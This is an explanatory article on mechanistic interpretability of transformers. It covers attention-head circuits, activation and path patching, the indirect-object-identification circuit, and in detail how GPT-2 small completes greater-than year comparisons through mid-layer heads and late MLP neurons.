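# Attention-head circuits for greater-than comparison, docstring completion and copy suppression

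## Attention heads, MLPs and the experiments that test them

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out what algorithm it runs. Much of their work on transformers, the networks behind current language models, concerns attention heads, which are small units that carry information from one place in a text to another. In 2023, three studies each tried to trace one behaviour of a small model to particular heads. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, asked how a model given the start year of a war favours later years for its end. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined a single head that lowers the probability of words already in the text. Both studies used GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The third study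 traced how a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions finds the next argument name.

The three analyses share a vocabulary and a few experimental techniques, most of which come from slightly earlier work on even simpler cases.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every token it predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector using an embedding matrix W_E. (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position.) This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each position to which every later part of the model adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. An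 unembedding matrix W_U converts the final vector into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block), so the model has 144 heads in total. L9H1 means head 1 of layer 9, with both layers and heads numbered from zero.

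A head does its work in two steps. At a position i it assigns an attention weight A_ij to every position j up to and including i, and it then adds to the stream at i a weighted sum of what it reads at those positions. Writing x_i for the stream at position i, Elhage and colleagues express this as

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

A_ij = softmax over j of (x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j)

The matrix W_Q produces a "query" at the destination and W_K produces a "key" at each source. The dot product of the query and key, which implementations also divide by a constant, sets the attention score. W_V extracts a "value" from the source, and W_O writes it back into the stream. The four matrices enter only in pairs, so one can analyse their products instead. The QK circuit, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, governs where the head attends, and the OV circuit, W_OV = W_O W_V, governs what it writes when it attends there.

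Multiplying both products by the embedding matrices expresses them in terms of tokens. W_U W_OV W_E is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and it gives the change in each output logit when the head attends fully to a given input token. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E is a table of the same size that gives the attention score between each pair of tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. In a one-layer model without MLPs, these tables describe the heads completely. In deeper models they are an idealisation, because the residual stream that later heads read contains much besides the original embeddings.

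Elhage and colleagues point out that, because the two circuits are separate, a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit compares "keep" with "in" or "at", the OV circuit connects "keep" with "mind" and "bay", and no part of the head handles all three words together.

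An MLP has a simpler formula but is harder to interpret:

m(x)_i = W_out GeLU(W_in x_i)

The MLP formula has no sum over positions, so an MLP cannot fetch information from elsewhere in the text and can only transform what heads have already brought to position i. GeLU is a smooth function that lets large positive inputs through and pushes negative ones towards zero. Because it is nonlinear, an MLP's computation cannot be multiplied out the way a head's can. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of their work. This was part of the reason they studied "attention-only" models, which have no MLPs. The docstring model is also attention-only, while GPT-2 small has MLPs.

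Layer normalisation also rescales the residual stream before each component reads it. Analysts usually fold most of this operation into the neighbouring weights and treat the remaining scale factor as fixed, so the logit effects they calculate from weights alone are correct only up to scale.

### Composition and the induction head

A head in layer 5 reads a stream to which the heads of layers 0 to 4 have already written. Elhage and colleagues call the use of an earlier head's output by a later head composition, and they distinguish its forms by the matrix through which the output enters. Suppose that an early head a has written W_OV(a) x_k into the stream. Substituting this into the formulas for a later head b gives one term for each form:

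- Q-composition, through b's queries: (W_OV(a) x_k)ᵀ W_QK(b) x_j
- K-composition, through b's keys: x_iᵀ W_QK(b) W_OV(a) x_k
- V-composition, through b's values: W_OV(b) W_OV(a) x_k

Q- and K-composition change where b attends, while V-composition changes what b moves. Under V-composition, the pair behaves like one "virtual attention head" whose attention pattern is the product of the two originals. The size of the matrix product roughly measures how strongly two heads can interact. For K-composition the score is ‖W_QK(b) W_OV(a)‖ / (‖W_QK(b)‖ ‖W_OV(a)‖), where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Elhage and colleagues subtract the value expected for random matrices. Such scores deserve some caution, since a software bug led the group to publish a diagram of a different quantity. The corrected version showed more composition in their two-layer model than they had first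 reported, although the main connection remained.

That connection underlies the induction head, the first head circuit that researchers understood well and the model for most later ones. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. At "Curie", a previous token head in an early layer writes information about the token before it, "Marie". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Marie" forms a query that matches the key at "Curie", because K-composition puts the previous token head's information into that key. The head attends to "Curie", and its OV circuit raises the logit of "Curie". The rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B], and it works for any pair of tokens, even in random strings. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define an induction head by two behaviours on repeated random sequences. It attends to the token that followed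 the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). The researchers had causal evidence that such heads account for most of the benefit that small attention-only models draw from earlier text, but only correlational evidence for large models. Prefix matching does not depend wholly on a reward for copying. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), prefix-matching scores fell but did not vanish when the training objective left out the loss on tokens that induction could predict.

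### Reading outputs as logits

Since the residual stream is a sum, and the logits depend on it linearly apart from layer normalisation, every head and MLP makes its own additive contribution to each logit. Multiplying a component's output by W_U shows which next tokens' logits it raises and which it lowers. This technique, called the logit lens, was first applied to the whole stream at intermediate layers, to give a running estimate of the model's prediction. Hanna and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues also apply it to the outputs of single components.

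The lens captures only direct effects, so it can miss the importance of a head that writes a vector with little meaning in terms of vocabulary, even if a later MLP uses that vector heavily. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens yields no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

Experiments also need a metric, and the most common is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of a specified wrong token. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than other metrics. It stays the same when a component raises both logits equally, and when a component adds a fixed amount to one logit, it changes by that amount. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.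 The logit difference can still mislead, because a model under test often starts out confident in the wrong answer, and an intervention that merely damages the model lowers that confidence and so appears to help.

### Ablation and activation patching

Weights and logit lenses indicate what a component can do. Researchers test whether the model's output depends on that component by replacing its activation and rerunning everything downstream.

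Zero ablation, the crudest method, replaces a component's activation with zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average over a set of prompts. This removes only what varies across the set, so the choice of set matters a good deal. Their task used sentences in which one name occurs twice. An average over those sentences would have preserved the fact that some name is repeated, so they averaged over sentences with three different names. Resample ablation uses the component's activation from one other prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) recounts the argument that zeros and averages both push the model too far from activations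 it could actually produce.

Activation patching generalises the idea. The experimenter chooses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that differs in some key respect. They run the model on the clean prompt, save its activations, and then run it on the corrupted prompt while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one. The difference between the prompts determines which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that track the language. Patching does not detect components that treat both prompts alike.

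Patching can run in either direction, and the two directions are not mirror images. Clean-to-corrupt patching, or denoising, inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether the behaviour returns. Corrupt-to-clean patching, or noising, inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour breaks; it is the same operation as resample ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the asymmetry with a toy circuit, to which some numbers can be added. Let heads A and B feed a component C, which produces a logit difference of 4 when it is active and 0 when it is not. On the clean prompt both heads carry the signal, and on the corrupted prompt neither does. Now patch head A alone:

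| Arrangement | Clean run | Corrupted run | Clean A in corrupted run | Corrupted A in clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C needs A AND B | 4 | 0 | 0: no change, A missed | 0: behaviour breaks, A found |
| C needs A OR B | 4 | 0 | 4: behaviour returns, A found | 4: no change, A missed |

In the AND case, a clean-to-corrupt patch of A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. In the OR case, a corrupt-to-clean patch of A alone has no effect because B still provides the signal. The same is true of patching B alone, so a researcher who patches one head at a time in the wrong direction will miss both heads.

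A head that depends on another head's work resembles an AND, and a head with a backup resembles an OR. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add the ADDER, in which each head contributes separately and patching in either direction detects the arrangement. They note that most automatic methods for finding circuits patch from corrupt to clean, and so tend to recover OR arrangements only in part. In their experiments, OR arrangements typically joined several backup paths for one function, and such methods would drop these paths.

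Clean-to-corrupt patching can also miss components in earlier layers. A clean activation from a late layer already contains the results of every clean component before it, so patching one late component can restore the behaviour without revealing which earlier components contributed.

### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input of every later component, so a drop in performance doesn't show whether the head affects the logits directly or through other components. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the change to chosen paths. Because the residual stream is a sum, a single connection can be patched by subtracting the sender's output on the original prompt from the receiver's input and adding the sender's output on the other prompt. Other components' inputs then change only as a result of the receiver's new output. This lets Hanna and colleagues change what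 MLP 10 of GPT-2 small contributes directly to the logits without changing what it passes to layer 11.

The definition of a direct path varies between studies. Wang and colleagues counted only other attention heads as intermediaries, so a direct path could pass through any MLPs between sender and receiver. Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP as a separate component. Under the first definition, a direct effect attributed to a head can be partly produced by an MLP.

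### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues developed these methods on indirect object identification (IOI), which became a standard test case. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store together, and the last clause breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of that clause. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". For GPT-2 small, it averages 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name for a typical sentence. The model prefers the right name in 99.3% of the sentences.

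The proposed circuit, the subset of components said to account for the behaviour, contains 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, and the S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads' attention away from "John" by Q-composition. The name mover heads (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) then attend to "Mary" from the last position and raise its logit. Two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging protects the model against serious mistakes, and McDougall and colleagues later studied L10H7. The circuit also includes eight backup name mover heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads compensated, an effect called self-repair.

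IOI is a good place to separate three claims that discussions of circuits often merge.

A component is *necessary* if the behaviour fails without it. The three name movers are barely necessary by this standard, though under normal conditions they contribute more to the answer than any other heads. Necessity also depends on the prompts and on what replaces the component. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation result supports a claim about that ablation's effect on the evaluated prompts, but does not yet show that the behaviour has a unique location.

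A set of components is *sufficient* if it can produce the behaviour while everything outside it is ablated. The usual measure is faithfulness, or how closely the circuit's performance matches the full model's. The IOI circuit reaches 87% of the original logit difference, but a simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads did no worse, so a good score is weak evidence that an account is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed subsets of heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The two agreed closely for random subsets, but a search for bad cases found subsets for which they differed by as much as 3.09, almost the whole effect. The MLPs also stayed intact throughout. Ablating all the MLPs after the first layer destroyed the behaviour, so the 26 heads are sufficient only together with MLPs whose role nobody had examined.

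Even in a purely additive model, necessity can hold without sufficiency, or the reverse. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* still treats noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency, while *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) warns against treating patching and ablation as measures of the same quantity. If a component contributes β times its activation α, patching it changes the output by β times the difference in α between the two prompts, whereas deleting it removes β times α. A component with a large activation that is the same on both prompts will therefore appear irrelevant when patched but vital when deleted.

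Showing that a component matters is different from understanding its function, since a head can matter greatly while its inputs and outputs remain obscure. For the name movers, there is separate evidence of function. They place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and when Wang and colleagues passed names through these heads' OV circuits, the same name was among the top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The function of the circuit's induction heads is less clear. They pass the usual tests on random tokens, but in this circuit their output marks the position of the repeated name, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

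Understanding a circuit should also allow predictions about new inputs. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should make it err more often. With an extra mention of "Mary" between the two mentions of the other name, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. However, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the extra "Mary", which the original analysis had not covered.

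The three 2023 studies apply these methods to different kinds of prompt and measure performance in different ways. Docstring completion has one right answer, so a logit difference suits it. In the greater-than task, a war can end in any of dozens of later years, which calls for a sum of probabilities. For ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when the two are identical. Percentages of "performance recovered" are therefore not comparable across the studies.

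| Study | Model | Behaviour | Prompts | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Favours end years later than the start year | Template sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Total probability of later years minus that of all other years |
| Docstring completion | Four-layer attention-only model | Names the next function argument | Generated Python functions with random words as argument names | Logit of the correct argument minus the highest logit among the wrong ones |
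| Copy suppression | GPT-2 small, head L10H7 | Lowers the logit of a predicted token that is already in the text | OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data | KL divergence from the intact model's output |

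## Greater-than: the heads that carry the start year

A model that completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32. The "32" appears several tokens before the position where the model makes its prediction, so the model has to move that information to the later position. Hanna and colleagues found that a few attention heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small move it, and that the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 then make the comparison.

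### The prompts

Every prompt follows the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the century and YY the last two digits of the start year. Hanna and colleagues used FrameNet, a database of English word meanings, to collect 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as "siege", "marriage" and "unemployment". They generated 10,000 prompts by combining nouns and years at random.

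GPT-2's tokeniser limits which years they could use. It relies on byte-pair encoding, which merges frequent strings into single tokens. The year 1732 is rare enough to remain two tokens, "17" and "32", but multiples of 100 and years in the twentieth century are single tokens. In ordinary text GPT-2 therefore never meets 1700 as "17" followed by "00", and it would be unfair to count "00" among the answers it might give. A start year that was a single token would also leave no separate YY token for a head to read. Hanna and colleagues excluded all such years, as well as the lowest and highest remaining year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer. The start years then run from 02 to 98. (The paper gives the centuries as 11 to 17 in one place, but in another it draws the 10,000 prompts from 768 valid years between 1000 and 1899.)

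GPT-2 small handles these prompts well. Its probabilities are low for years up to YY, rise abruptly just after YY, and decline 15 to 20 years later. Hanna and colleagues suspect that this decline reflects how long wars, dynasties and pilgrimages tend to last in the training data. The model's most likely continuation was correct every time, as were 98.6% of its five most likely continuations. When the prompt stopped before the second XX, so that the model also had to supply the century, 94% of the probability on its 100 most likely tokens went to valid continuations.

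### Probability difference and cutoff sharpness

Hanna and colleagues define two measures of performance, writing p_y for the probability of the two-digit year y:

probability difference = Σ p_y over y > YY, minus Σ p_y over y ≤ YY

cutoff sharpness = p_(YY+1) − p_(YY−1)

Both range from −1 to 1. Suppose that for the start year 1732 a model produced this invented distribution:

| Next token | 30 or lower | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 to 99 | Not a two-digit year |
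|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.08 |

The probability difference is (0.08 + 0.78) − (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.03) = 0.80, or 80%. The start year counts as a wrong answer, and probability on other tokens lowers the score by lowering the first sum. The cutoff sharpness is 0.08 − 0.01 = 0.07, or 7%.

The second measure, cutoff sharpness, guards against a model that ignores the start year. A model that always answered "99" with certainty would score 100% on probability difference but zero on cutoff sharpness for every start year up to 97. Sharpness does not itself measure greater-than. A good score also need not be large, because when dozens of years are valid, the first valid year can receive only a small share of the probability.

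On the 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averages a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. The standard deviations are 19.3% and 7.2%, so performance varies considerably from prompt to prompt.

### Searching backwards from the logits

Hanna and colleagues found the circuit by path patching, working from the output towards the input. They paired each prompt with a copy in which "01" replaces the last two digits of the start year, so that 1732 becomes 1701. A component that receives its input from the copy behaves as though the war had begun in 1701. If it normally favours years after 1732, it will now favour years after 1701, many of which are wrong for the original prompt.

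A model that followed the false year completely and spread its probability evenly over 02 to 99 would score 61% when the true start year was 1720 and −61% when it was 1780. Its average over all start years from 02 to 98 would be zero. But GPT-2 small puts more probability on the first two decades after the start year, so following the false year should push its average below zero.

Because both prompts have the same noun, century and wording, the search can detect only components whose output depends on YY. It misses those that recognise the template or signal that a two-digit number should come next.

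The token embedding at the last position belongs to the second "17" and contains nothing about YY, so only the 144 heads and 12 MLPs can carry that information to the logits. Hanna and colleagues first patched the direct path from each of these 156 components to the logits and recorded the change in probability difference. To save computation, they used 490 prompts, about five for each start year. MLPs 8 to 11 and one head, L9H1, had the largest direct effects.

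This did not explain how the MLPs get the start year, since an MLP cannot read from other positions. Hanna and colleagues next tested which components affect the answer through each of these MLPs, starting with the last. For MLP 11 there is only one path to patch, from the component through MLP 11 to the logits. For MLP 10 there are two, because its output reaches the logits both directly and through MLP 11. The number of paths doubles with each step back, since a signal can pass through or skip each later MLP in the circuit.

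| Receiver | Routes from the receiver to the logits | Components it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | – | MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11; L9H1 |
| MLP 11 | 1 | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 |
| MLP 10 | 2 | MLPs 8 and 9 |
| MLP 9 | 4 | MLP 8; L9H1 |
| MLP 8 | 8 | L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H10, L8H8, L8H11 |

Within a layer, the heads run before the MLP, so L8H8 and L8H11 can feed MLP 8, while L9H1 first enters at MLP 9. Many of the heads also had weaker direct effects on the logits, so Hanna and colleagues included those connections in the circuit. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) supports part of this circuit by a different method. It approximates the model's MLPs with wider, sparser networks whose units are easier to interpret, and it also traces a route from earlier layers through L9H1 to MLP 10.

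The search patches from corrupt to clean, so it can miss a head that has a backup. Hanna and colleagues also kept the components whose patching changed performance "significantly" without setting a numerical threshold, which leaves some room for judgement about the weaker heads.

### Seven heads or eight

The paper's text lists seven heads: L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H10, L8H8, L8H11 and L9H1. Other versions of the list differ, which matters for reproducing the circuit.

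The text refers to heads L7H10 and L8H11, but the captions of the figure showing the heads' attention patterns and outputs refer to L7H11 and L8H10, probably because someone swapped the last digits. Two other figures, one of which plots attention against the start year, use the label L7H10. An appendix also describes L7H11 as a head that was not in the original circuit and that the model uses for a different kind of prompt.

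On the published evidence, the seven heads are secure members of the circuit and L6H1 is a borderline one. The same appendix counts L6H1 among the heads missing from the original circuit, but the poster that Hanna and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2023 lists it alongside the paper's seven. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) gives the same eight heads when it compares its own results with the manual circuit. The README in Hanna's GitHub repository, *hannamw/gpt2-greater-than*, contains no head numbers, but it describes a script, circuit_discovery.py, that repeats both the search and the analysis of each component's role. Rerunning the script could show how strong L6H1's effect is.

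### What the heads read and write

The heads attend from the last position to the YY token. To see what they move from there, Hanna and colleagues applied the logit lens to each head's output and plotted the results as a grid, with the prompt's start year on one axis and the candidate end year on the other. The plots show a diagonal because the heads' outputs raise the logit of the start year itself, such as "32" for a war that began in 1732. A head that performed the comparison would instead raise the logit of every year above YY, filling a triangle on one side of the diagonal.

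Hanna and colleagues interpret the spike that the lens shows at YY as information about the start year, which the heads write to the residual stream for later components to use. It is written in the same directions that the model uses for output tokens. They do not read the spike as the model's provisional guess, because 32 is one of the wrong answers. The heads supply the operand of the comparison, and the triangular pattern first appears in the outputs of the MLPs.

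The lens ignores layer normalisation, so Hanna and colleagues checked these plots with a method that includes it. They patched the direct path from a component to the logits and subtracted the patched logits from the originals. The effects differed in size from the lens results but had the same pattern. The researchers report that this holds for all their lens results, including those for whole heads.

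The heads consistently attend to the YY token, but how strongly they do so varies with the year. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which summarises the circuit as a reference case, describes a consistent focus on this token whatever its value, which could overstate how steady the attention is. When Hanna and colleagues plotted the attention of L7H10 against the start year, it rose and fell without any simple relation to the number, and it was rather low for 01. Replacing a head's input with the "01" version therefore changes the year that the head carries and also weakens the head's attention to that year.

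*Beyond Components* (2025) examines the weights of L5H5, L6H9 and L9H1. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simpler ones, to split each head's QK circuit into ranked directions that each contribute part of the attention score. In both L6H9 and L9H1, several directions separately gave high attention to the start-year token, so these heads do not depend on a single "find the year" direction. This is evidence about where the heads attend, but not about what information in the prompt makes them attend there.

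### Is the circuit sufficient, and is it necessary?

Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by giving most of the model a prompt with the false year "01". The true prompt could influence the answer only through the circuit's connections: from the heads to the late MLPs and the logits, between the late MLPs, and from those MLPs to the logits. Every other input to the late MLPs came from the "01" prompt and pushed towards wrong answers.

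Under these conditions, the probability difference on the 10,000 prompts was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the intact model. The paper reports this as 89.5% of the original performance, although 72.7 divided by 81.7 is 89.0%. The cutoff sharpness rose to 8%, from 6.0% in the intact model. These differences suggest that the components outside the circuit probably increase the probability difference and make the cutoff between valid and invalid years less sharp.

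The test shows that the circuit is sufficient only in a limited sense. The heads computed their outputs from entirely clean input, so everything that feeds them in the earlier layers still processed the true year. The rest of the model processed a well-formed sentence about an event that began in 1701, and it could still indicate that the next token should be a two-digit year. The result shows that the circuit carries most of the information that distinguishes one start year from another, but not that seven heads and four MLPs could complete the sentence by themselves. Later evaluations that ablate the rest of the model in other ways test a different claim.

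The complementary experiment gave the circuit the "01" prompt and everything outside it the true prompt. The probability difference fell to −36.6%. It would have averaged about zero if the model had lost track of the start year and spread its probability evenly over the later years of the century. The clearly negative score is consistent with GPT-2 small using the false year and putting most of its probability on years soon after 1701. Giving the correct year to the components outside the circuit was not enough to restore the correct answer.

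This result shows that the circuit as a whole is necessary for these prompts, but it is weaker evidence about the heads. The experiment also corrupted the four late MLPs, which carry out the comparison, and that alone might have caused much of the damage. Better evidence for the heads comes from the search, in which Hanna and colleagues patched each head separately, and from the experiments on the heads' inputs.

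### From the embeddings to the heads

The circuit described so far starts in the middle of the model. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues extended it back to the input by examining what shapes the heads' output, treating queries, keys and values separately.

The values at the YY position carry the number. Patching them with the "01" input disrupted the circuit completely, while patching the queries and keys with it reduced performance by 15% relative to the partial circuit. The queries and keys matter somewhat because the heads' attention to the YY token varies with the year, which mainly affects the strength of the signal.

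Another round of path patching traced those values to MLPs 0 to 3 and to three heads in the first layer, L0H1, L0H3 and L0H5. The layer 0 heads receive only embeddings as input, and MLP 0 also depends mainly on the token embeddings. The later MLPs depend on the earlier ones and on L0H1, except that MLP 2 does not depend on MLP 1. The keys depend on mostly the same components as the values.

The complete route for the number 32 therefore runs as follows:

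1. The embedding matrix turns the token "32" into a vector at its own position.
2. L0H1, L0H3, L0H5 and MLPs 0 to 3 process that vector, still at the same position.
3. The seven heads of layers 5 to 9, attending from the last position, read the result through their values and write a spike at 32 into the stream there.
4. MLPs 8 to 11 use the spike to favour 33 and later years.

Hanna and colleagues tested this longer circuit in the same way, but also corrupted most of the inputs to the heads' keys and values. The probability difference was 71.5%, which is 87.5% of the full model's and 98.3% of the partial circuit's, so adding the early layers to the explanation barely lowered the score. The cutoff sharpness rose again, to 10.5%, so the extended circuit has a considerably sharper cutoff after the start year than GPT-2 small does.

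The paper calls this the full circuit, but Hanna and colleagues set the queries aside and gave them entirely clean input during the test. Different components influence the queries than influence the keys and values. According to a code comment in auto_circuit's *Greaterthan official*, a later reimplementation, these clean inputs amount to a very large number of connections. The reimplementation includes only those from earlier MLPs to the queries, so its circuit differs from the one that scored 71.5%, and results for the two are not interchangeable.

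The gap matters because a head at the last position uses its queries to locate the start year. The template suggests one possible mechanism. The last token, "17", has already occurred, followed by "32". An induction head at this position would attend to "32" and raise its logit, as the seven heads do. To find the match, such a head needs keys at the "32" position that contain the preceding token, "17". But "17" is the same in the true prompt and its "01" twin, so the search would have missed a component that supplied it. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. They give stronger evidence for which number the heads carry, and for most of the path it takes, than for how the heads locate it.

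## Greater-than: the MLPs that do the comparison

MLPs 8 to 11 turn the spike that the heads write at the start year into a preference for later years. Hanna and colleagues showed how the neurons in one of these MLPs combine to produce this preference, but they could not establish which property of the number the neurons rely on.

### The four MLPs

MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after the start year, which appears as a triangle on the logit-lens grid of start years against end years. MLP 11 also raises the logits of later years, but only for about the first 50 years after the start, which Hanna and colleagues interpret as a limit on how long an event can last. MLP 8 produces only a diagonal, like the attention heads, and shows no sign of a comparison.

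The lens captures only direct effects on the logits, so Hanna and colleagues also measured what each MLP contributes through later MLPs. They fed the false year "01" into an MLP's direct path to the logits, then into its paths through later MLPs, and recorded how far performance fell each time.

| MLP | Logit-lens pattern | Drop when the direct path gets "01" | Drop when the indirect paths get "01" |
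|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Diagonal at the start year | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | Triangle over later years | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | Triangle over later years | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | Roughly the first 50 later years | No figure given | No later MLP to pass through |

These percentages are not shares of a total. The direct effects of MLPs 8, 9 and 10 add up to 98% even without MLP 11. Performance can fall by more than 100% because a patched MLP boosts some wrong years, as happened when the whole circuit was given the false year.

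MLP 8 thus acts mainly on the later MLPs, MLP 9 acts on both the later MLPs and the logits, and MLP 10 acts mostly on the logits. It is unclear what MLP 8 does for the later MLPs. It might convert the start year into a form that they can use more easily, but a diagonal in the lens is too little evidence to confirm this. The reference answer in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* groups all four MLPs as a single "Greater-Than Computer" whose members directly boost every later year. An automated agent that correctly gave MLP 8 a separate role would contradict that answer.

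Hanna and colleagues also tested other circuits of similar size in a similar part of the model. Circuits that broke every path from the input through the heads and MLPs to the logits performed very poorly. If at least one path survived, performance rose with each component shared with the original circuit, and the MLPs made the largest difference. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* reports a probability difference of 0.768 for the published circuit and 0.727 for the same circuit with most of the MLPs ablated as well. This drop of about four percentage points suggests that the MLPs outside the circuit add little to the comparison once the heads have passed on the year.

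### Why a single neuron cannot compute greater-than

Hanna and colleagues chose MLP 10 for a closer look because its direct effect is so large. It has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, its activation, and multiplies a fixed output vector by it. Multiplying that output vector by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's fixed profile over the possible next tokens. If a_n(s) is the activation of neuron n for start year s, and d_n(y) is the entry for end year y in its profile, then

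contribution of neuron n to the logit of y = a_n(s) × d_n(y)

The start year affects only the first factor, so it can scale the profile up or down but cannot change its shape. Greater-than requires the shape to change. If a war began in 1745, the years 50 and 60 are both valid and should get a similar boost, but if it began in 1755, only 60 is valid. No fixed profile can boost the two years similarly in the first case and separate them in the second. A neuron whose profile rises steadily with the year would favour later years over earlier ones, but it would have no cutoff at the start year.

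Several neurons with different profiles can produce a moving cutoff if the start year changes their relative activations. In an invented example with three neurons and five candidate end years, neuron A has an activation of 1 for every start year. For the start years 20, 40 and 60, neuron B has activations of 1, 0.25 and 0, and neuron C has activations of 0, 0 and 1.

| | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
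|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile of neuron A | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Profile of neuron B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Profile of neuron C | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum for start year 20 (A + B) | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum for start year 40 (A + 0.25 B) | −2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum for start year 60 (A + C) | −2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

In each sum, the valid years have positive values and the invalid years have negative ones. None of the three neurons makes the comparison on its own. Neuron A gives late years higher values whatever the start year, B raises the values for 30 and 50 when the start year is early, and C lowers the value for 50 when the start year is late.

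### The neurons of MLP 10

To find the neurons that matter in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues patched each neuron's direct path to the logits with the "01" input and ranked the neurons by how much this hurt performance. Most of the 3,072 had almost no effect. The important ones resemble the invented neurons in some ways. The fourth most important neuron always raises the logits of later years, like neuron A. The third contributes nothing for start years between about 10 and 50 but has a distinct pattern for all others. The tenth lowers the logits of all the candidate years when the start year falls in roughly the last decade of the century. Few valid two-digit answers remain then, so this may reduce the probability the model gives to two-digit years overall.

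The sum of the top 10 neurons' contributions forms a rough triangle. With the top 100 or 200, the triangle is much clearer, and for each start year the values rise consistently between that year and the next. The improvement is gradual because one neuron's contributions, laid out as a grid of start years against end years, form a matrix of rank one, so the sum of k neurons has rank at most k. A perfect step at each of the 97 start years needs a rank of nearly 97, so ten neurons can only give a blurred version. One or two hundred neurons, still only 3% to 7% of the MLP, could in principle give a sharp one.

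Hanna and colleagues found that patching the top 10 neurons together produced the same pattern of effects as adding up their separate effects. They saw the computation similarly divided among neurons in the other MLPs, though they studied only MLP 10 in detail.

This is good evidence that the comparison emerges from a sum over neurons, but the evidence for the sums consists only of heatmaps, with no probability difference reported for a model reduced to the top 10 or 100 neurons. The ranking is also based only on direct effects on the logits, so it may miss neurons that matter because MLP 11 uses their output.

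A larger question concerns the activations. Something must make a neuron active for one range of start years and inactive for another.

### Does the model use the order of the numbers?

The residual stream may represent years in order, with 31 close to 32 and far from 80. A neuron could then respond to a range of start years based on their position in that order. Alternatively, its input weights could pick out each year in the range separately, without using the order.

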